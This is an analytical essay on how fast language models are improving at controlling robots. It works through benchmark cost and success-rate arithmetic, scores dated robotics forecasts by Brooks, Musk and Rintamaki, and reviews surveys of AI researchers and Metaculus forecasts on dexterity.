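According to Playground, the top language model fully finishes one in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. The $115 covers only the model's computing charges and includes the failed attempts. If *c* is the cost of an attempt and *p* is the success rate, then

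$$\text{cost per completed task}=\frac{c}{p}$$

With *p* at 0.1, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. If these stayed the same, a higher success rate would have the following effect:

| Success rate | Cost per completed task | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $115 | 30 minutes |
| 25% | $46 | 12 minutes |
| 50% | $23 | 6 minutes |
| 90% | $13 | 3.3 minutes |
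| 100% | $11.50 | 3 minutes |

The savings shrink as the robot gets better, and even perfect reliability can't bring the cost below $11.50. A person who earns $20 an hour makes $1 in three minutes. To compete on price, the model would also have to use less computing per attempt, or computing would have to get cheaper. Easier tasks already cost less. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt, and Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*, reports $0.94 per run for GPT-6 Astra on basic tasks in September.

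The $115 is also an average over tasks of varying difficulty. A model may succeed at some tasks nearly every time and never at others, in which case paying for more attempts won't get the others done. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, also prevent a second attempt.

### What other testers found

Playground evaluates robot models for developers, so it benefits when people pay attention to robot rankings. Other tests support its finding that the newest language models are much better than those from September.

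The robotics infrastructure company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a pair of real robot arms, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 attempts per model, the difference is too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before, and earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon.

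Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only its notes and code. It then had ten attempts in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Fable 5.2 in 43.

The results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A year earlier, Physical Intelligence's robots could fold laundry for hours, though they had different bodies and were trained for the job. The tasks at which GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect depend heavily on reasoning and on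 placing a finger or a rigid part in the right position, while laundry changes shape as soon as the robot touches it.

A test in September showed a similar pattern. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Playground reports that the leader's odds on precision tasks have since risen 21-fold, after a year without measurable progress. That is encouraging, but it is another relative figure and does not give the absolute success rate.

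A dedicated robot model still leads on at least one benchmark. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led RoboDojo's main simulation leaderboard with a success rate of 36.05%, ahead of OpenAI's entry. This doesn't make Playground's ranking wrong, because an index that combines several benchmarks can have a different leader from any one of them. But "ahead of every dedicated robot model" is true only of the index, not of every test.

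Combining the two kinds of model may work better than either alone. 机器之心's *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026) describes RoboDoctor, a system in which a general model supervises a smaller robot policy. The general model checks the policy's proposed movements, corrects those likely to fail, and plans the movements itself if the policy is very bad at a task. The system scored 57.1 across 54 listed RoboDojo tasks, including the simulated ones. Another group combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 and reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). The two scores cover different sets of tasks, so we can't tell from them which combination is better.

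### Nine in ten within a year?

Playground calculates that if the pace of progress since September holds for another year, the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at about $12 and three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. The table above shows that the dollar and time figures follow almost entirely from the higher success rates.

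The two forecasts differ so much because of compounding. The leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but about every five weeks since September. Over a year, the growth would be

$$2^{12/5}\approx 5.3\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2^{52/5}\approx 1{,}350$$

Success rates would rise much less than this. Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in the odds of success, from 1:9 to 9:1, while raising it from 10% to 25% requires only a threefold increase.

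A forecast based on the five-week figure is fragile because the figure comes from less than three months of data and depends heavily on two product releases. GPT-6 Astra, from early September, has a rating 317 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of those points within eight days in November. The best rating had risen by only 36 points in the previous nine weeks or so, and a trend fitted to those weeks would have given a doubling time of about seven months, longer than the two-year average.

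The slower forecast could also be too optimistic. In the year to August 2026, the leader's odds rose 2.4-fold, less than half the 5.3-fold growth that the two-year trend implies. If success rates kept the same relationship to the index, the top system would complete about one in six of the hardest tasks after another year like that.

There is a reasonable case for expecting faster progress than that. XDOF's results suggest that the November jump was not a quirk of Playground's method. The odds of success in XDOF's test nearly tripled in about eleven weeks, or doubled every seven weeks. Reaching a success rate of nine in ten on RoboDojo-RC would require the odds to double about every eight weeks, which is slightly slower than the pace XDOF measured. But they would have to keep doubling at that pace for a whole year, and XDOF's comparison also ends just after the jump.

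Playground found that language models with better coding scores usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes the developers have started training their models specifically to use robots, though its data can't confirm this.

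If so, the November gains could be the easy ones from a first serious effort, or the start of a long series. Language models have often improved quickly once developers began training them for a particular kind of work, so more large gains seem likely. For November 2027, the evidence fits anything from a quarter to nine in ten, and another year without a jump like November's would put the result near the bottom of that range. Even nine in ten would apply only to this benchmark's tasks, which are far less varied than ordinary manual work.

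### If general progress carries over to hands

Coding skill alone seems to carry over only partly to robot control. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's average position on coding benchmarks rose from the 64th percentile to the 84th, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding position rose less, from the 79th percentile to the 86th, but the odds implied by the robot rating grew about sixfold. A forecaster who assumes that robot control will improve automatically with general AI should therefore expect slower progress than the recent leaders made.

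This approach could still shorten timelines considerably. A language model developer can improve every robot that uses its model by releasing a new version, without first collecting recordings from each type of arm. The developer can also spend far more on computing than most robotics companies. Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap would matter less, because the model would get much of its knowledge of objects and tools from text, images and code.

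Speed is a harder problem to fix. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds between movements. A cup that slips off a table 75 cm high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before the model has chosen its next move. When someone had GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, it managed only five seconds of walking because the model couldn't produce commands quickly enough. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) paused their simulator while models worked out what to do, but a real robot can't be paused while it is losing its balance.

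A slow model is well suited to tasks where everything stays still between movements. It can put a box on a shelf or move a chess piece even if it takes several seconds to plan each step. It can't directly stop an object from slipping, catch something, keep its balance or react to a person's moving hand. Many ordinary jobs include a moment that requires this kind of quick reaction. Pulling a shirt sleeve right side out is mostly slow work, but the fingers have to tighten as soon as the cuff starts to slide.

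Writing code partly solves the problem of slow reactions, because a program can react much faster than the model that wrote it. The model could write a loop that reads a touch sensor hundreds of times a second and tightens the grip whenever it detects a slip. This works when a simple rule describes the right reaction. Such a rule is much harder to write for cloth, where the right reaction depends on how the whole garment is moving, so a trained policy is probably better.

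General models could also help build those policies. Researchers have already used GPT-6 Astra to turn recordings of a real robot into a simulation where a policy could practise, and Williams expects others to use it to produce training data. The finished policy can be small and fast. Manifold AI says that a compressed version of its robot model plans a set of movements in under 40 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher who doubts that models like Astra will take over robotics, told Williams that robots would probably need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed.

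## Dated predictions by roboticists and company leaders

Nobody can check Playground's forecast of nine in ten until November 2027, but several older forecasts about robots have already reached their deadlines. Rodney Brooks, the critic of learning from video, has kept the most thorough public record. *My Dated Predictions*, which he published on 1 January 2018, contains forecasts about self-driving cars, robots and space travel. He made them because he had noticed that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after it has been shown to work. He promised to review the forecasts every year until 2050.

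Brooks dates his forecasts either "no earlier than" a given year, which is wrong only if the event happens before that year, or "by" a given year, which is wrong only if the event hasn't happened by then. The table compares his main robot forecasts with some more optimistic ones. Quotations are in the forecaster's own words, except those for Elon Musk and the unnamed executive, which are in the words of the person who reported the forecast.

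| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that can "navigate around just about any US home", including steps and clutter | No earlier than 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | Right about the lab, by his account; the rest open |
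| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that gives "physical assistance to the elderly over multiple tasks" | No earlier than 2028 | Open, though Brooks has marked it right |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that does "the last 10 yards of delivery", from vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | Right about the lab, by his account; use still open, though Brooks has marked it right |
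| Brooks, March 2025 | "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" | January 2036 | Open, with no agreed measure |
| Musk, January 2025 | Tesla will make 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | End of 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | Tesla will start selling Optimus "to the public by the end of 2027" | End of 2027 | Open, but he now expects to start with companies |
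| Musk, December 2026 | "a useful Optimus humanoid made at scale" | About the last quarter of 2027 | Open |
| Head of a humanoid company, 2025 or earlier | Its robots will be in "10% of US households" | 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Benjie Holson, September 2025 | The hardest of his household challenges will take up to a year and a half | About March 2027 | Mostly too pessimistic: a robot won gold in three of five events within three months |
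| Jacob Rintamaki, early 2026 | Robots "could be human speed" at handling objects, and at least 90% reliable across general-purpose work | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |

### What Brooks predicted about robots

The grade for Brooks's forecast about hands depends on what "generally available" means. He evidently means hands that do dexterous work in ordinary use, because he commented in 2018 that widely deployed robot hands had not improved in 40 years. No hand on the market comes close to meeting that standard. If the phrase meant only that anyone could buy a hand with many joints, the forecast was already wrong when he made it, because the Shadow Hand was on sale by then.

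In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles. He called progress with jointed hands very slow and said that "learning methods have failed to accelerate performance". He was writing about hands with fingers, so Physical Intelligence's results with two-jaw grippers don't directly contradict him. But readers wouldn't learn from the scorecard that, a few weeks earlier, learning had more than doubled the company's throughput on two difficult tasks.

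His home navigation forecast is the most carefully written because it gives separate dates for a demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. In July 2026 he complained that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Two months later, Figure partly addressed this complaint by testing its robots in 30 rented homes, but it scored them on three chores, not on whether they could climb steps or find their way around nearly any home.

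Helping an elderly person into and out of bed, or on and off a toilet, requires a robot to support the person's weight and respond when the person leans or grabs at it. Brooks points out that many makers are now building lighter humanoids, which do less damage when they fall but aren't strong enough for this work. He had expected governments to fund the necessary research as populations aged, but says they didn't. He also notes that food-delivery robots on city streets still involve at least three people per order: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

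In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks made a newer forecast that robot dexterity would remain "pathetic". He has since added that it may "improve markedly" in those ten years and still be pathetic, which makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. A robot that did half of all household chores at half human speed would be far better than anything available today, but Brooks could still call it pathetic.

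### Brooks as his own judge

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks marked his elder care and delivery forecasts as right on 26 July 2026, about 17 months before their deadlines. He did so because he had allowed at least ten years for each and had found no real progress after more than eight years.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than six weeks later, and the fastest gains ever measured on robot benchmarks followed. Those gains don't bring a robot that can lift someone out of bed much closer. Going from no reliable demonstration to a deployed product in 17 months would be extraordinary, so Brooks is probably right. But a "no earlier than" forecast about an improving technology is most likely to fail near the end of its term, so closing the question early leaves his forecast untested in the period when it was most likely to fail.

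The form of Brooks's forecasts also protects him from being proved wrong. For his four 2018 robot tasks, he gave seven "no earlier than" dates and only one "by" date, 2040 for hands, to which he added "(I hope!)". Delay can't make the seven "no earlier than" dates wrong. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every hard problem in robotics would go years without an error, but those forecasts wouldn't help anyone plan a factory.

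Brooks sometimes seems to treat his dates as rough estimates as well as lower limits. He wrote in July that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated the ability in a lab. A delay would only threaten those dates if they were more than lower limits. As estimates, the dates have been somewhat early, and he says he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

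Self-driving taxis were the hardest test of his predictions. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let riders choose any pickup and drop-off point, even within just part of a major US city. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", "8 years earlier than I predicted". He did not count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck.

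That decision is defensible, since a robot that needs remote help is less autonomous than one that doesn't. But he applied a looser rule to his forecast that no such service would reach 50 big US cities before 2028. He agreed to count Waymo's service for that forecast, despite its remote staff, when he was confident that it couldn't reach 50 cities in time. Under the looser rule, his 2032 forecast failed.

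He was also generous to himself on another prediction. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he gave himself credit when language models took off in 2023, even though they are a form of deep learning. But he doesn't decide every doubtful case in his own favour, since he marked himself too optimistic about conversational agents with long-term memory.

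In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an online discussion of the previous year's review, one reader objected that his standard for self-driving was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another suggested moving the forecasts to an outside platform such as Metaculus, where someone else would decide the outcomes.

Brooks also has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. In the July post he contrasted Waymo's remote staff with the wheeled robots that his company, Robust.AI, sells, and said his robots "just work". But he has also built humanoids himself, starting at MIT in 1992, and he says a slide from his 1998 talks has much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use now. Between 2012 and 2018 his previous company delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories, which few other critics of humanoids have done. One of those robots ran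 for 35,236 hours before it shut down in late 2025.

### What his record still shows

Despite these faults, the record is useful because Brooks made his predictions when many people were promising much earlier dates. He has collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he says none had come true.

If the 18 were independent, the conventional 95% upper bound on the success rate of such forecasts would be

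$$1-0.025^{1/18}\approx 18.5\%$$

The predictions weren't independent, because the executives were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors. A more generous judge might also count one or two of them as correct because of Waymo. The record is still dismal, and humanoid companies are making their promises under similar conditions.

Brooks can be too cautious about how fast the use of complicated hardware grows once it works. He admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before his 2018 post and more than 500 times in the eight years after it. That is growth of 38% a year. This doesn't hurt his score because he never made a forecast about Falcon 9, which shows that a forecaster's choice of questions can matter as much as the accuracy of his answers.

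His record is therefore a good reason to doubt short deadlines from people selling robots. It is much weaker evidence about whether general dexterity will arrive in 2032 or 2045, because most of his predicted dates are consistent with either year.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast Optimus production and sales several times. According to the Chinese commentary *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), in January 2025 he expected Tesla to make 10,000 of the robots that year. In January 2026 he acknowledged that none was doing really useful work in Tesla's factories.

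That admission concerns the robots' work rather than how many Tesla built, but other evidence suggests that the company came nowhere near 10,000. Tesla reported its first production-quality humanoids only in October 2026 and gave no figures for output or orders, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the company still has no fleet of robots collecting data. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

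Musk's next target was the end of 2027. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that Tesla would start selling Optimus to the public by then, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot says …* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). In October he kept that date but said Tesla would deliver first to other companies, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December he repeated this and said homes would follow as production grew, according to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026). He also said Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, which *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) rightly treats as a target.

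One way to measure this kind of drift is to compare how far a deadline has moved with how much time has passed:

$$s=\frac{D_2-D_1}{t_2-t_1}$$

Here *D*₁ is the completion date announced at time *t*₁, and *D*₂ is the date announced later, at *t*₂. An *s* of 0 means the project is on schedule, and an *s* of 1 means the completion date moves back a month for every month that passes. If a project has *R* months left on its official schedule and keeps slipping at the same rate, it will take *R*/(1 − *s*) months to finish, so at *s* = 0.5 a project scheduled to finish in one year will take two.

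In January 2025 Musk expected large numbers of robots by the end of that year. In December 2026 he expected them around the last quarter of 2027. Both times, he expected mass production in about a year. His date moved by nearly two years in just under two years, so *s* is close to 1. The comparison is rough, because making 10,000 robots and making a useful robot at scale are different milestones. The date for outside sales did not change from January to December 2026, which is a better sign, although selling to industrial buyers is an easier goal than selling to the public.

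Musk has become more specific about the unsolved problems. In October he listed the AI, the mechanical design and durability, which includes making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that still have reliability problems. Most of a production line designed for a million robots a year is in place at Fremont, California, but Musk said it would take at least a year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week.

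He also promised that, within a month or two of the October call, there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. That deadline falls around 21 December. Even a genuine video would be of little use to industrial customers, who need to know how often the robot fails and how long its fingers last.

### A tenth of American homes

Brooks also says that the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, whom he doesn't name, promised robots in a tenth of US households by 2030. The country has roughly 130 million households, so that would take about 13 million robots.

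At its full planned rate, Tesla's Fremont line would make 3 million robots in three years. Tesla hopes that a second factory in Texas will eventually make 10 million a year, so the promise isn't physically impossible. But a company would have to start building at that scale almost immediately, and its robot would have to be one that people could leave alone in the house. In September, Figure's robots still failed nearly half of their trials in unfamiliar homes.

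Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, which suggests that they expected very large sales eventually. But a valuation is a poor substitute for a forecast of how many homes will have a working robot by a certain year, because it has no deadline and can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Human speed at 90% reliability

The boldest forecast with a near deadline comes from Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, an essay on his newsletter. He called it "a very provocative claim" and based it on the many ways robot developers could improve their systems at once, including simulation, internet video, recordings from wearable cameras, teleoperation and giving models longer to work out an action. He cited a 1X paper that used 900 hours of wearable-camera video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and thought parts of such a recipe could grow more than 100-fold during 2026.

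He was right about the data. A hundred times 900 hours is 90,000 hours, and by September Figure was collecting recordings of human activity fast enough to pass that amount in less than two days. Robots also became much better, but the effect of more data is much harder to forecast than the amount.

With less than four weeks left, robots aren't close to either half of his claim. Figure's robot takes several times as long as a person to fold towels, and the best policy on Playground's benchmarks reached 80% success on fewer than half of the tasks. Robots do exceed 90% on particular jobs they have trained for, such as sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz, so the forecast would nearly have come true without the words "general-purpose".

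Rintamaki protected himself in another way, perhaps without meaning to, by writing "could be", which gives no probability. Missing the prediction is a serious error if he meant an 80% chance, but a minor one if he meant 20%. He also conceded that the available tests were primitive, so even if the prediction had come true, people would have argued about whether it had.

### How to write a forecast that can be wrong

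Brooks, Musk and Rintamaki disagree about robots, but their forecasts are hard to grade for similar reasons. A forecast should specify a task, a level of reliability, and whether it concerns a demonstration, a product or wide use. The phrase "useful work" specifies none of these. Holson's challenges include most of these details, so it was easy to tell that he had been too pessimistic.

The last condition matters because the delays can be long. Brooks's August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates research, hype, deployment at scale and effects on the whole economy. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. He estimates that a finished product takes 20 years or more to spread, even if it is software,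 and longer if it is hardware. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different, although Falcon 9 suggests that some cycles may be getting shorter.

Definitions also change before predictions come due. Brooks notes that "flying car" used to mean something that could drive on a road and now means an electric helicopter without wheels. He expects companies to keep calling their robots humanoid even if the robots have wheels, three arms or suction cups. A forecaster can avoid much later argument by writing down at the start whether a remote operator is allowed and by letting someone else judge the result.

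A forecast also needs a probability. The usual way to grade one is the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to each event, *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Zero is a perfect score, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

A question of this kind could be based on Figure's home test. Will a robot on sale to the public by the end of 2029 complete 90% of the same three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, within twice the time a person takes and with no remote help? Suppose a sceptic gives this a 5% chance and an optimist gives it 80%. If no robot manages it, the sceptic scores 0.0025 and the optimist 0.64. If one does, the sceptic scores 0.90 and the optimist 0.04.

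This scoring is fairer to Brooks than the complaint that his forecasts can't fail. A "no earlier than" date is risky when other people expect the event sooner, and if Brooks had attached a probability to his, Waymo's early arrival would have badly hurt his score. The scoring would also give him little credit for safe predictions, because a forecaster who gives 5% to something everyone else puts at 4% has no advantage over them.

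## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting platforms

Brooks, Musk and Rintamaki chose their own questions and attached no probabilities to their answers. Surveys and forecasting platforms put the same question to many people and usually ask for probabilities, which makes the results easier to grade. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys include a few tasks for robots, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. The forecasts were too early for robots folding laundry and far too late for AI mastering advanced mathematics.

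### Who answered, and what they were asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third.

| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
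| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at those two, three more AI conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

Each person received a few randomly chosen tasks, so each task got far fewer answers than the total number of respondents. In 2016, only 30 people answered the question about laundry and 35 answered the one about LEGO. In 2023, each task got about 250 answers.

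A task counted as feasible if a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab wanted to. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's three answers, showing the probability that the task is feasible by year *t*, and averaged the curves of all *N* people:

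$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The surveys' headline date is the year when the averaged curve, *F*, reaches 50%. Other writers use the median answer to the question of when the chance will reach 50%, which can give a different date. For the LEGO task in the 2016 survey, the averaged curve gives 8.4 years and the median answer is 10 years.

### Laundry, LEGO, a race and a new house

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median answers from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The table adds the 2023 results and what robots had done by December 2026.

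| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Almost certainly not met |
| Beat the best runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Probably met in April 2026 |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Not met |

Over six years, the forecast date for laundry moved back by five and a half years. That is a slippage of 0.92 on the measure applied to Musk's dates for Optimus, where 1 means the goal stays equally far away. The LEGO date moved back by only one year in that time. After Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers, the 2023 answers for laundry and LEGO differed from the 2022 answers by less than a year on average, and chance could easily explain the difference.

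To meet the standard in the laundry question, a robot must fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The speed requirement is the harder one. Figure's robot takes about five times as long as a person to fold towels, which are easier than shirts. Google DeepMind's latest robot model worked 20% to 30% faster than an earlier one, and it would take about seven successive gains of 25% to multiply speed by five. The question doesn't specify which clothes the robot must fold, so a judge might accept T-shirts alone or also require the sweaters and button-up shirts that a shop sells.

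Summaries of the question often change it. Alexander's table shortens it to folding "as well as the best humans", which is a higher standard than matching the median shop worker. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a 2023 blog post from the think tank Rethink Priorities, shortens it to "as well as humans", which leaves out speed. Physical Intelligence's robots might soon meet that standard for T-shirts.

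The LEGO task requires a robot to build any set, including large ones, from its pieces and instructions. It must use "non-specialized robotics hardware", which rules out a machine designed for bricks. If a robot places each piece of a 1,000-piece set correctly 99.9% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. To finish 90% of attempts, it would need about 99.99% accuracy per piece, unless it could find and fix its own errors. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20 attempts.

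In the wiring question, a robot must "install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans", given the information an electrician would get. The work involves drilling through timber, pulling cable through walls and fastening stripped wires inside small boxes. At the Beijing games, a person still controlled the robotic hand that won the cable-connecting event.

Running is the exception. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, faster than the best human runners in a standalone 5 km race. Its premapped course and crew of handlers probably don't disqualify it, because the survey question only requires a two-legged robot to win "through city streets". The 2016 respondents got this date about right, and the 2022 respondents predicted a date six years too late.

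"Feasible" means a lab could do the task within a year if it tried, so the lack of a working robot doesn't prove a forecast wrong. This hardly matters for laundry, since several well-funded companies have worked on folding for years. But probably few labs have tried to wire a house, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence against that forecast.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast the answers to public questions and earn points for accuracy. Two of its most popular questions are about when somebody will announce a general AI system. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted the one with the easier criteria, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, do well on the SAT college entrance exam,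 interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game, none of which tests physical ability.

Barnett (2020) posted a harder version that August, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a longer Turing test that includes images and audio, answer expert-level questions on many subjects, pass programming interviews and use a robot to assemble a complex model car. The table gives the median forecasts on several dates. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus, and the 2026 figures come from copies kept by Longterm Wiki.

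| Date of forecast | Without a robot test | With a robot test |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

All of these forecasts predate the autumn's gains in robot control, so forecasters may have changed their dates since. The dates have swung widely before. Alexander reports that the forecast for the easier question began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply around April 2022. He found no good reason for the rise. Forecasts for the two questions mostly moved together, which suggests that forecasters were reacting to news about AI in general rather than about robots.

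In October 2025 the two medians were just over six years apart. Besides the robot test, the harder question requires more knowledge, programming skill and a tougher Turing test, so the gap doesn't show only the extra time that forecasters expect dexterity to need.

Another problem is that a gap between two medians can differ greatly from the typical delay. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

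| Future | Easier question met | Harder question met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2040 | 14 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The medians are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, but the median delay is one year. Metaculus publishes a separate distribution for each question and doesn't show how each forecaster pairs the dates. The distributions are also wide. In late October 2025, the middle half of the forecast for the harder question ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

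Different people answer the two questions, and they update their forecasts at different times. The early and mid-2025 forecasts in the table are about three years apart, and by October the gap had doubled. Robots were improving during those months, so the gap probably hadn't widened because of problems with robot hands.

Even a perfect estimate of the delay would apply only to one model car kit, and a company could train a robot on that kit for months without getting near general dexterity. Conversely, a robot with excellent hands wouldn't count unless the same system also passed the written tests. The criteria that Matuschak quotes require the system to be unified enough to "verbally report its progress and identify objects" as it works.

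### Expert panels since 2025

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel that puts new questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

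The panel has been less useful for forecasting robotic dexterity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round of questions, from 2026, none of which isolates manual skill. They covered AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of human-level AI, and progress on a benchmark that measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete.

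Researchers at Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan which household tasks machines could take over. Their average answer is the title of a Fox Business article, *About 40% of domestic tasks could be automated in a decade*. But the experts rated grocery shopping as the easiest task to automate, and a computer can order groceries without touching anything, so the 40% can't be read as a forecast of robotic dexterity.

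### Mathematics before laundry

By February 2023, the 2016 forecasts looked fairly good. *Scoring forecasts* gives them a Brier score of 0.21 across 32 tasks, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Moving every date 1.5 times further away or closer made the score worse. *Scoring forecasts* also judges that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and games.

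The errors have since grown in both directions:

| Task | 2016 median | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Met by 2026 | At least 25 years too late |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | Not met by December 2026 | At least 5 years too early |

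The first two outcomes are Alexander's judgements, and people can disagree about them. *Scoring forecasts* marked the essay task as not yet met in early 2023, citing a teacher who had rated two of ChatGPT's history essays below average.

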